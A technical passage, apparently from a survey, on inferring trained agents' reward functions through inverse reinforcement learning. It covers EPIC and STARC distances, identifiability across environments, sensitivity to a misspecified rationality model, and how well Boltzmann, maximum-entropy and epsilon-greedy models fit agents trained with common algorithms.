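Researchers who test an inference method on an agent with a known reward need a measure of distance between rewards that ignores differences that don't affect behaviour. Euclidean distance doesn't ignore them. For the two steps towards the goal, the original corridor reward is (0, 1) and the altered one is (4.5, −4). These are 6.7 apart, although they produce the same behaviour. The rewards (0, 0.01) and (0, −0.01) are only 0.02 apart, but the first makes the agent seek the goal and the second makes it stay away.

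Arora and Doshi's test, which judges an inferred reward by its optimal policy, can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned reward correctly goes to A. The error appears only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

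Their alternative, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, compares the rewards directly. It first removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions the user chooses. Any potential added to R cancels out. In the corridor, with uniform distributions over the three states and the potential applied to every pair of states, both rewards convert to −0.23 for the step from s0 to s1 and 0.47 for the step from s1 to the goal. (The calculation also requires rewards for impossible jumps. Before shaping, entering the goal from either other state gives a reward of 1, and every other transition gives 0.) EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution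 of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

A small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the return an agent loses under one reward by following the optimal policy for the other. Gleave and colleagues proved this for any transition dynamics, provided that the chosen distribution covers the transitions the two optimal policies make. Their bound is proportional to the magnitude of the rewards. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue that regret should instead be judged relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. EPIC guarantees little when that gap is small, which can happen even if the rewards are large.

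Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is their own family of distances. A STARC distance removes both potential shaping and next-state redistribution, divides each result by its size, and measures how far apart the two are. One way to do the first step is to fix any policy, such as choosing actions at random, compute its value function V under the reward in question, and replace the reward with

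E[R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

where the average runs over the next states that the action can lead to. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low regret.

For the lever, EPIC treats a reward of 1 for either room as different from a reward of −10 for room A and 12 for room B, while STARC treats the two as identical as long as the odds stay even. STARC therefore suits checking whether an inferred reward is right for the environment in which the observer saw the agent. EPIC is stricter, which makes sense if the odds may change.

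Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the negated reward was correctly higher, at 1.71, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have thought the shaped copy was seriously wrong.

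### Observing several environments or discount factors

A second environment can remove the remaining ambiguity. Suppose an agent in the same corridor has a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original reward, it still walks to the goal. Under the altered reward, entering the goal from s1 is worth −4, but stepping back and moving back and forth between s0 and s1 forever is worth about −3.67. If this agent walks to the goal, the observer can reject the altered reward.

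Cao and colleagues proved that we can recover a reward up to an added constant from the policies of two maximum causal entropy agents that share it, if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ suitably. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward. Amin and Singh needed far more than two environments because their agents never make mistakes, so their policies show only which action is best, while a noisy agent's policy also shows how much better it is.

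*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the condition into a test that a computer can run. The formula for R at the start of this section holds in both environments, and setting the two expressions for R equal gives a system of linear equations for the two unknown value functions. With n states there are 2n unknowns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the system has rank 2n − 1. All 100 random environment pairs with 18 states passed the test. A 100-state grid world also passed, with the agent's moves going astray 20% of the time in one version and 40% in the other.

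Rolland and colleagues proved that, without further restrictions, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, if the wind changes direction by itself, an agent that enjoys a north wind behaves just like one that doesn't care, since neither can change it.

One such restriction is a smaller hypothesis space. In the corridor, an observer who considers only rewards for the state entered, regardless of where the agent came from, can discard the altered reward because it gives −5 for entering s0 from s1 and 0 for staying at s0. Cao and colleagues determined when a single agent reveals a reward that depends only on the state. With deterministic transitions, call two states linked if the agent can move to either one from the same state, which may be one of the two. The reward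 is identifiable up to a constant if and only if such links connect all the states, as they do in the corridor. The restriction can also exclude the true reward. For example, the standard Reacher reward penalizes large actions, which a reward on states alone cannot express.

All these results assume exact action probabilities. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a case in which two environments pass the rank test, but small errors in those probabilities can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The agent wants to be in one of two states. In the first environment its actions have no effect, and in the second one action has a very slight effect. Its behaviour is almost random in both, so the opposite of its true reward fits nearly as well. The paper therefore replaces the pass-or-fail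 test with a measure of how much the dynamics differ, and proves that a reward recovered from two sufficiently different environments transfers to any other environment.

The choice of environment matters too. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned from lessons in one works in both, but a reward learned from lessons in the other does not. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of environment. Their algorithm first observes the agent in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one where its remaining uncertainty about the reward would affect behaviour most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Its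 guarantees apply to rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

For trained networks, the harder assumption to meet is that the agent acts optimally in every environment for one unchanging reward. If the floor becomes slippery but looks the same, a network with frozen weights and no memory will produce the same action probabilities as before. Setting v to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward α log π(a | s), which produces the policy π under any dynamics. If the two environments pass the rank test, this is the only consistent reward up to a constant, and the observer will conclude that the agent's goal is to take the actions it already takes. Researchers can avoid this by changing things the network can observe, such as walls or the position of the coin. They can also retrain the network in the new environment, but it may then learn a different goal.

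### Predicting behaviour under changed dynamics

An observer with data from one environment often wants to predict what the agent will do in another. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models cannot guarantee correct predictions. If the transition probabilities change at all, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly will have the wrong optimal policies in the new environment. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. However small the change, rewards that were indistinguishable before it can be as far apart as 1 after it under their standard STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

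In the lever example, a tiny change in the odds can make predictions from the inferred reward wrong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for either room, and the inferred reward is −1,000 for room A and 1,002 for room B. At even odds, the lever is worth 1 under both rewards. If the odds shift to 51% for room A, the lever is still worth 1 under the true reward but about −19 under the inferred one, which would lead us to predict that the agent will leave it alone.

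Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour nevertheless proved that a reward inferred from a single agent does transfer to sufficiently similar dynamics. The two results are compatible because their proof covers only rewards of limited size that depend on the state and action, which excludes the extreme lever reward. Larger changes in the dynamics can still lead to wrong predictions. If someone locks the door between s0 and s1 in the corridor, the agent can no longer earn anything, so it has no reason to prefer either action. An observer who recorded the altered reward as "4.5 for stepping right at s0" would predict that the agent will push at the locked door forever. Recording it as "4.5 for getting from s0 to s1" avoids this error, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics as long as it uses the state the agent actually reaches.

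An observer needs to know the reward up to a constant to predict behaviour under arbitrary new dynamics, but may need less to predict behaviour in one particular environment. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward consistent with two observed agents gives optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing an agent there would not narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a 400-state grid world where wind pushes the agent. The reward was unidentifiable, as the theory implies, but after observing agents under four wind distributions, they could train an optimal agent for a fifth.

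## Theory: what happens when the assumed rationality model is wrong

The results so far assume that the observer knows the correct rationality model. Nobody who studies a trained network knows this, because the network's action probabilities come from its weights and need not follow any standard formula. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the behaviour. Skalse and Abate worked out which mismatches leave the inferred reward intact in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and studied how wrong the reward can become when the mismatch is small in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

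### A definition of robustness

Both papers treat a rationality model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The agent has a true reward R* and acts according to a function g, so the observer sees the policy g(R*). The observer believes that the function is f and looks for a reward that would produce this policy under f. The 2024 paper calls f robust to misspecification with g, up to a tolerance ε, if four conditions hold:

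1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart, so the observer's answer is close to the truth.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards are at most ε apart, so the observer would also do well if f were correct.
3. f can produce every policy that g can, so the observer never meets behaviour that the assumed model rules out.
4. f and g are different functions, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

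The distances here are STARC distances, which are about 0.5 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The 2023 paper instead uses two yes-or-no standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Both papers assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the agent's policy exactly.

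### Errors that the standard models tolerate

The Boltzmann-rational model meets the weaker standard even for many agents that are not Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate proved that it recovers the right optimal policies for any agent that gives every action a positive probability and makes the best actions in each state the most likely. This includes an epsilon-greedy agent with a low error rate. It also includes a network that makes few mistakes in familiar states and many elsewhere, as long as the best action remains the most likely one everywhere.

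By the stricter standard, an observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent can be wrong about β but nothing else. The true β may be any positive number and may depend on the agent's reward, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose, for example, that an agent in the three-state corridor wants to reach the goal but steps the wrong way 10% of the time in both s0 and s1. To explain this behaviour with β = 1, the observer needs a value gap of log 9 ≈ 2.2 between the two actions in both states. The goal reward cannot produce equal gaps, but a reward that only penalises steps to the left, by 2.2 each, fits the behaviour exactly and has the right optimal policy. If someone moved the goal to the left, an observer who relied on this reward would wrongly predict that the agent keeps stepping right.

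By the stricter standard, the maximum causal entropy model likewise tolerates a wrong α but no other error. Neither it nor the Boltzmann-rational model can be substituted for the other. In the example with three paths from A to B, suppose path 3 is worth 0.1 more than the others. With α = 1, the road that leads to paths 1 and 2 has a soft value of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so a maximum causal entropy agent takes this slightly worse road 64% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality would conclude that the road is better and infer the wrong optimal policy. Agents trained with an entropy bonus, as in soft actor-critic, may well behave like this.

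The optimality model tolerates no error by either standard. It assigns different sets of optimal actions to rewards with different optimal policies, so any departure from optimality looks like either optimal behaviour for some other reward or behaviour that no reward can explain.

### Why a wrong beta changed the answer at the fork

The theorem's tolerance for a wrong β relies on the observer's freedom to rescale the reward, so it is consistent with the fork example, where the leading goal switched from "wants right" to "indifferent" once β passed 3.3. If an agent goes right exactly 80% of the time, an observer who can rescale the reward infers a value gap of 1.39 when assuming β is 1 and 1.39/4 ≈ 0.35 when assuming β is 4, and in both cases infers that the agent prefers right.

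The observer at the fork couldn't adjust the gap, because the three candidate goals fixed it at 1, 0 or −1. With β = 4, an agent with these goals would go right 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. None of these rates matches 80%, so the third condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The observer also saw only five steps instead of the exact policy, but the disagreement grew with more data, so the fixed scale was the main cause.

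Researchers often fix the scale of the reward without meaning to, by using a short list of goals with set payoffs or a prior that bounds each reward, like Ramachandran and Amir's. If the assumed β is too low, even the largest reward within those bounds may be too small to explain a reliable agent. Inferring β along with the goal, or leaving the scale free, avoids this problem but doesn't help with an agent whose reliability varies from state to state.

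### Small changes to the policy

A small error in a rationality model can cause a large error in the inferred reward if the model is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly. Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct model guarantees a nearly correct reward only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. They also proved that no continuous model has this property for any tolerance below 1, the largest possible distance. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

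When an agent's preferences are weak, a small error in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred preference. At the fork with β = 1, an agent that values right 0.01 more than left goes right 50.25% of the time, while one with the opposite preference goes right 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the policy is enough to mistake one agent for the other, even though their rewards are exact opposites. Estimating the policy from a limited number of runs can easily introduce an error of that size.

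Skalse and Abate don't find this example very worrying by itself, because few agents will have a reward so close to zero. But their theorem also covers rewards of any fixed size, and potential shaping shows why fixing the size doesn't prevent the problem. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of 5 at s1 and no other reward gives 4.5 for stepping from s0 to s1 and −5 for leaving s1 in either direction. This reward expresses no preference. Adding 0.01 or −0.01 for reaching the goal gives two large, almost identical rewards that express opposite preferences. The theorem no longer applies if the observer first removes the shaping and then fixes the size of what remains, which amounts to assuming that the agent has definite preferences.

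A very reliable agent's choices show clearly which of two actions it prefers, but estimates of how strong that preference is depend on extremely rare mistakes. With β = 1, picking the better action 99.9% of the time implies a value gap of 6.9, while picking it 99.99% of the time implies a gap of 9.2.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that an observer with the wrong discount factor cannot be sure of recovering even the optimal policies. They presumed that a small error would still give similar policies, but their 2024 paper proved that it does not always do so. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the agent's, none of the three standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 unless actions have no effect on the next state.

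The altered corridor reward, with its potential of 5 at s1, illustrates the mechanism. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot tell it from the original reward. If the agent's real discount factor is 0.5, the altered reward gives these returns from s0:

- Going to the goal returns 4.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5.
- Stepping to s1 and back returns 4.5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2. Each further round trip is worth a quarter of the one before, because it starts two steps later, so shuttling forever returns 2 + 0.5 + 0.125 + … = 2/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 2.67.

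An agent with the altered reward would therefore move back and forth between s0 and s1. If the agent walks to the goal instead, the altered reward is wrong, but the observer cannot tell.

A smaller error in the discount factor does the same damage if the potential is larger. If the real value is 0.89 and the potential at s1 is 100, the altered reward gives 90 for stepping to s1, −99 for going on to the goal and −100 for stepping back. Going to the goal then returns 90 − 0.89 × 99 = 1.89, and shuttling returns (90 − 0.89 × 100)/(1 − 0.89²) ≈ 4.81. The theorem allows potentials of any size, but a prior that favours small rewards would make this altered reward improbable, so the damage in practice depends heavily on the prior.

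Restricting the hypothesis space can remove the problem. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows that only entering the goal carries a reward, the value gap at s1 is (1 + γ)/γ times the gap at s0. This ratio is 3 for a discount factor of 0.5 and about 2.1 for 0.9, so the observer can work out the agent's discount factor from how often it errs in each state. Without that restriction, an observer who assumes 0.9 when the true factor is 0.5 can reproduce the ratio of 3 by adding a small penalty for stepping back from s1, and never learns that 0.9 was wrong. Skalse and Abate similarly note that if the reward is certain to lie on a single transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, and their negative result doesn't hold.

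Wrong assumptions about the environment's dynamics can cause errors through next-state redistribution, which changes how reward is spread across possible next states while keeping its expected value the same. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that steps right lands directly to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. With matching values in the other directions, the agent behaves identically under both rewards. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the two rewards are opposites. An observer who wrongly assumes a dry floor infers the same reward in both cases, because the behavior is the same. The two true rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so the inferred reward is at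 least 0.5 away from one of them.

Researchers who study artificial agents usually know the simulator's dynamics and the discount factor used in training. This is an advantage over studying people, whose discount rates psychologists can only estimate. But the training discount factor may not match how the agent behaves. A partly trained agent may collect nearby rewards and ignore distant ones, as if its discount factor were much lower.

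### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion but began with a negative result. For any data set with continuous actions and any assumed model, they constructed an agent whose policy is as close as desired to the assumed one for every state and every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The agent's policy gives extra probability to tiny intervals around the actions that appear in the data.

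Hong and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1. It prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny region next to 1. An observer who sees it pick 1 wrongly infers that it prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues think the observer's data is unlikely to coincide with the agent's quirks like this in practice.

Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some constant c. It must hold for both the real and the assumed policy. The expected squared error then obeys

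E[ ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Halving the divergence halves the bound.

In the fork example, let θ be the value gap and set β = 1. If the agent goes right with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.197 at a gap of 1 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. Since c is the smallest curvature over the possible gaps, the factor 2/c is about 10 if gaps of up to 1 are possible and about 113 if gaps of up to 4 are. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the hypothesis space includes agents that rarely make mistakes.

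Log-concavity can also fail when the agent plans several steps ahead. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up from the centre is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing the agent move up then supports two separate ranges of θ, and a small change in the model can shift the best estimate from one range to the other.

In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed policy approached the real one. Some agents navigated grids where they could take a nearby reward of 1 or a riskier route to a reward of 3. These agents either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. Others played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position. The assumed policy was trained with soft actor-critic, and in one test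 the observed agents differed only in having had less training. This test is the closest to inferring a trained network's goal, and it suggests that the inference can still work when training is incomplete. But in every experiment, the observer had to infer only a single number and already knew the rest of the reward function.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and measure errors by the ordinary distance between parameters, which can be small even for rewards with opposite meanings. They also call strong log-concavity opaque and note that Hong and colleagues don't show whether it usually holds. These objections matter a great deal when the hypothesis space contains every possible reward, but less when the unknown is the position of a landing pad.

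The same difference reconciles two theorems that appear to conflict. Hong and colleagues proved that an error in the discount factor changes a maximum causal entropy policy by at most an amount proportional to that error, so under their conditions the error in the inferred reward is bounded in the same way. Skalse and Abate's negative theorem depends on cases like the altered corridor reward, which Hong and colleagues exclude by assuming that a single reward fits best.

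### Simulated agents with systematic biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage from a wrong model by building agents with known biases, each created by altering one part of the Bellman equation. Some agents planned only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic about random outcomes, and others cared only about the best moment of a trajectory. In one set of tests, the agents acted in 20 random environments with 10 states each, and the observer computed an exact posterior over 64 candidate rewards. The score was the negative logarithm of the true reward's posterior probability.

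When the observer assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10, the posterior could be worse than the prior. In one example, a short-sighted agent is in a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. The agent goes to the nearby reward because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to reach the larger one. The observer infers that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the other, because a Boltzmann-rational agent would go to it only if that were true.

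The observer could avoid such errors without an exact model. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, for instance when the observer assumed a low discount factor but the agent had a fixed planning horizon.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased agent can reveal more about its reward than an optimal one if the observer models the agent correctly. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all of them. The observer's score was 1.383 (lower is better), barely better than the log 4 ≈ 1.386 it would get by guessing among four equally likely rewards. A car that planned three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, and the score improved to 0.690. Because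 mistakes can be informative, the main danger is assuming the wrong pattern of mistakes.

The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that the effects were catastrophic in some cases. For example, game software may block certain moves before the network chooses. An observer who doesn't know this could take the agent's failure to jump a wall as evidence that the agent doesn't want the coin behind it. Viano and colleagues (2021) proposed an IRL algorithm meant to be less sensitive to errors in the observer's model of the environment's dynamics.

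### Whether simplicity can separate goals from planning errors

An observer who distrusts all the standard rationality models might try to infer the model and the reward together, preferring the simplest combination that fits the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work. They define a planner as any function from rewards to policies, and look for planner-reward pairs that produce the observed policy.

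Without a preference for simplicity, every reward is possible, because some planner ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. To formalise simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

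- A planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged. The corridor agent may want to reach the goal and plan well, or it may want to avoid the goal and plan as badly as possible. Because the reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program, a preference for shorter programs doesn't favour either explanation.

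Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible account of a human is more complex than the useless pairs, because it has to specify many particular biases. Their evidence comes from human psychology, so the conjecture may not hold for networks. The argument about reversed signs applies to any policy, including a network's. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and their results hold for languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

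An observer of a trained agent has evidence from how it was trained as well as from its behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the training procedure is a planner, because it turns a reward function into a policy. Paired with the training reward, it reproduces the agent exactly. But simplicity doesn't single out this pair either, because negating the reward and adding one sign change to the procedure gives the same policy and is about as short. The original pair also contains the training reward by construction, so it would give the coin as the goal even for the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin.

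### Calibrating the model on reference agents

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply. For artificial agents, one natural source of these assumptions is a set of reference agents with known rewards. The observer measures how these agents' actions depend on their rewards and assumes the same relationship holds for the agent under study.

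Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried a version of this on simulated agents that were short-sighted, overconfident or inconsistent over time. They first trained a neural network to act as the planner, using tasks with known rewards. They then held the planner fixed and adjusted the reward in new tasks until the network's output matched the observed policy. The method assumes that an agent plans the same way across similar environments.

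Learning the planner could give more accurate reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural planner was so much less accurate than an exact planning algorithm that it lost more than it gained. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between a fully learned model and a fixed one. With reference agents, the observer could keep an exact planner and fit only a few numbers, such as the discount factor, a fixed error rate and β. Chan and colleagues found that the right kind of bias matters more than its exact strength, which supports this approach.

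A more serious difficulty is that researchers know the reward a reference agent was trained on, but not the goal it learned. Suppose they calibrate β on an agent that was trained to collect the coin at the right-hand end of the five-cell corridor. They move the coin to the left-hand end, and the agent still steps right from the middle cell nine times out of ten. Under the coin reward, stepping left is worth 9 and stepping right 7.29, so the best-fitting β is −log 9/1.71 ≈ −1.28. A negative β describes an agent that prefers worse actions, like Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner. Researchers using this β would take the next agent's run to the right as a sign that it wants something on the left. If they allow only positive values, the fit drives β towards zero, and no behaviour then counts as evidence for any goal.

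Researchers can reduce this risk by training the reference agents with the coin in varied positions, so that the training reward favours the coin over the end of the corridor. But those agents are then trained differently from the agent under study, and may make different mistakes. By Skalse and Abate's results, a uniform difference in reliability would do little harm as long as the scale of the reward is not fixed, but a difference in which states cause mistakes could distort the inferred ranking of policies.

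Even a perfectly calibrated model cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so the observer still needs a second environment or a restricted hypothesis space. To test whether a calibration transfers, researchers can hold out some of the reference agents, vary the amount of training and the network design, and count how often the fitted model recovers the held-out agents' rewards. If the best-fitting β varies widely across reference agents, the distribution of those values can serve as the prior on β for the agent under study.

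## Measurements of how well noisy-rationality models fit trained policies

A trained agent's mistakes depend partly on its training algorithm, which researchers usually know, so the algorithm helps an observer choose a rationality model. If training fully converged, some algorithms would produce a policy that exactly matches one of the standard models, and others would produce a policy somewhere between them. But real networks rarely converge fully, so researchers have to measure how well the chosen model fits.

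### What the training algorithm implies

Soft actor-critic gives the closest match because its objective, reward plus α times entropy, also defines the maximum causal entropy model. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the softmax rule for action probabilities is the unique solution to this objective. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) proved that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to the best policy in the class the designer allows, if the number of actions is finite. The practical version adjusts α during training until the policy's average entropy reaches a target, so an observer with access to the training run can read off the final α instead of guessing it.

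The match is less exact for simulated robots. Their policy networks typically output a Gaussian distribution over movements, which has a single peak. If an arm can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the optimal distribution has two peaks, which a Gaussian cannot represent. Haarnoja and colleagues also tested their agents using only the mean action. An observer who records an agent run this way sees no randomness in its actions, so the α from training no longer applies.

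Some training methods, especially for language models, also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. According to *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), the optimal probability of an action is then proportional to its reference probability times exp(Qsoft/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy goes right at a fork 80% of the time and the reward is the same in both directions. The trained agent will still go right 80% of the time, and an observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 will infer that going right earns 1.39 more reward. An observer who has access to the reference policy can remove this error by dividing the agent's action probabilities by those of the reference policy.

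A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the value of each action. During training, a DQN agent usually explores epsilon-greedily, so an epsilon-greedy model describes it well. With exploration switched off, the agent always takes the same action in a given state. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions, also produces a policy without randomness. The optimality model fits such agents only in states where training has succeeded, because in other states they make the same mistake on every visit.

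Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) matches none of the four models. As Haarnoja and colleagues point out, PPO and similar algorithms use entropy only as a regulariser. The usual implementation adds a bonus for randomness in the current state but leaves later bonuses out of the returns. If training with a constant bonus α converged fully, each action's probability would be proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the ordinary value of taking the action and then following the agent's own noisy policy. Such an agent would allow for its later mistakes, as the maximum causal entropy model assumes. Given three equally good paths, however, it would divide its choices evenly at the first junction, as the Boltzmann-rational model assumes. Without a bonus, mistakes become rarer as training continues, so their frequency depends on the length of training as well as on how much reward they lose.

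### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of noise

Exploration shows how much the choice of model can matter. Suppose that an agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0.9 and −10 under its true goal, and that it is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. The two models assign these probabilities:

| Value of the action | Boltzmann-rational, β = 5 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
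| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| −10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.05 |

Researchers often measure such probabilities in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. One exploratory step into the worst action lowers the true goal's log-likelihood by 55 nats under the Boltzmann-rational model and by 3.0 under the epsilon-greedy model (3.4 if the random choice can also land on the best action). A rival hypothesis that the agent is indifferent gives each action a probability of one third, so the same step lowers its log-likelihood by only 1.1 nats. The agent must then take the best action about 87 times under the Boltzmann-rational model, but only twice under the epsilon-greedy model, before the true goal's likelihood catches up with that of the rival hypothesis.

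The agent takes the worst action about once in 20 steps, so under the Boltzmann-rational model, collecting more data strengthens the evidence for the wrong conclusion. Every 20 steps shift the evidence by about 43 nats towards "indifferent" under that model, and by about 14 nats towards the true goal under the epsilon-greedy one.

Fitting β prevents this collapse but introduces a subtler error. The best-fitting β is about 0.21, low enough to make the disastrous action plausible. The model then assigns probabilities of 48% to the best action and 47% to the second-best, but the agent actually takes them 90% and 5% of the time. A false reward of 1 for the best action and 0 for the other two fits the behaviour perfectly, with a β of 2.89. An observer who compares how well the two rewards fit would conclude that the agent doesn't mind the outcome worth −10.

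Switching exploration off before recording avoids the problem, but sometimes the only records come from training. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches an agent while it is still learning. They stress that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration". If the observer knows only that the agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can recover at most which action is best. Such an agent may distribute its remaining mistakes in any way, so how often it makes a mistake need not reflect how much reward it loses. They also studied an agent that is Boltzmann-rational about its current value estimates. They proved that if these estimates converge to the true values quickly enough, the observer can recover the values themselves from the average frequency of each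 action, once the overall level of the rewards is fixed.

### Unfamiliar states and repeated mistakes

All of these end points apply only if training has corrected the policy in every state, but an agent learns from the states it visits. In a state it has rarely or never visited, its action probabilities depend on how the network generalises from other states, and a serious mistake may be as likely as a minor one.

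Reliability can also vary for reasons unrelated to how much return a mistake loses. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model chose optimal moves less often when it was further from the goal. A Boltzmann-rational agent would show the same pattern, since it loses less return from mistakes made far from the goal. But after they controlled for other factors, accuracy fell most consistently as the grids got larger and the walls denser, and distance mattered much only in the larger grids. A larger grid does not by itself change how much return a wrong step loses at a given distance from the goal, so a model with a single β cannot account for this. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference.

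*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes replacing β with a function β(s) that varies by state. The proposal concerns models of people, but it would suit an agent that is reliable in familiar states and erratic elsewhere. However, the extra freedom makes goals harder to infer. With two actions in each state, a freely chosen β(s) can compensate for any gap between their values, so the behaviour reveals only which action the agent prefers, which is hardly more than the optimality model reveals. Researchers who study artificial agents could restrict β(s) by making it depend on something they can measure, such as how often the agent visited similar states in training.

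Repeated mistakes are a separate problem for the softmax rule. The rule is equivalent to adding fresh random noise to the value of every action at each step and then picking the action with the highest total. The noise is independent from step to step, so the model treats each mistake as unrelated to earlier ones.

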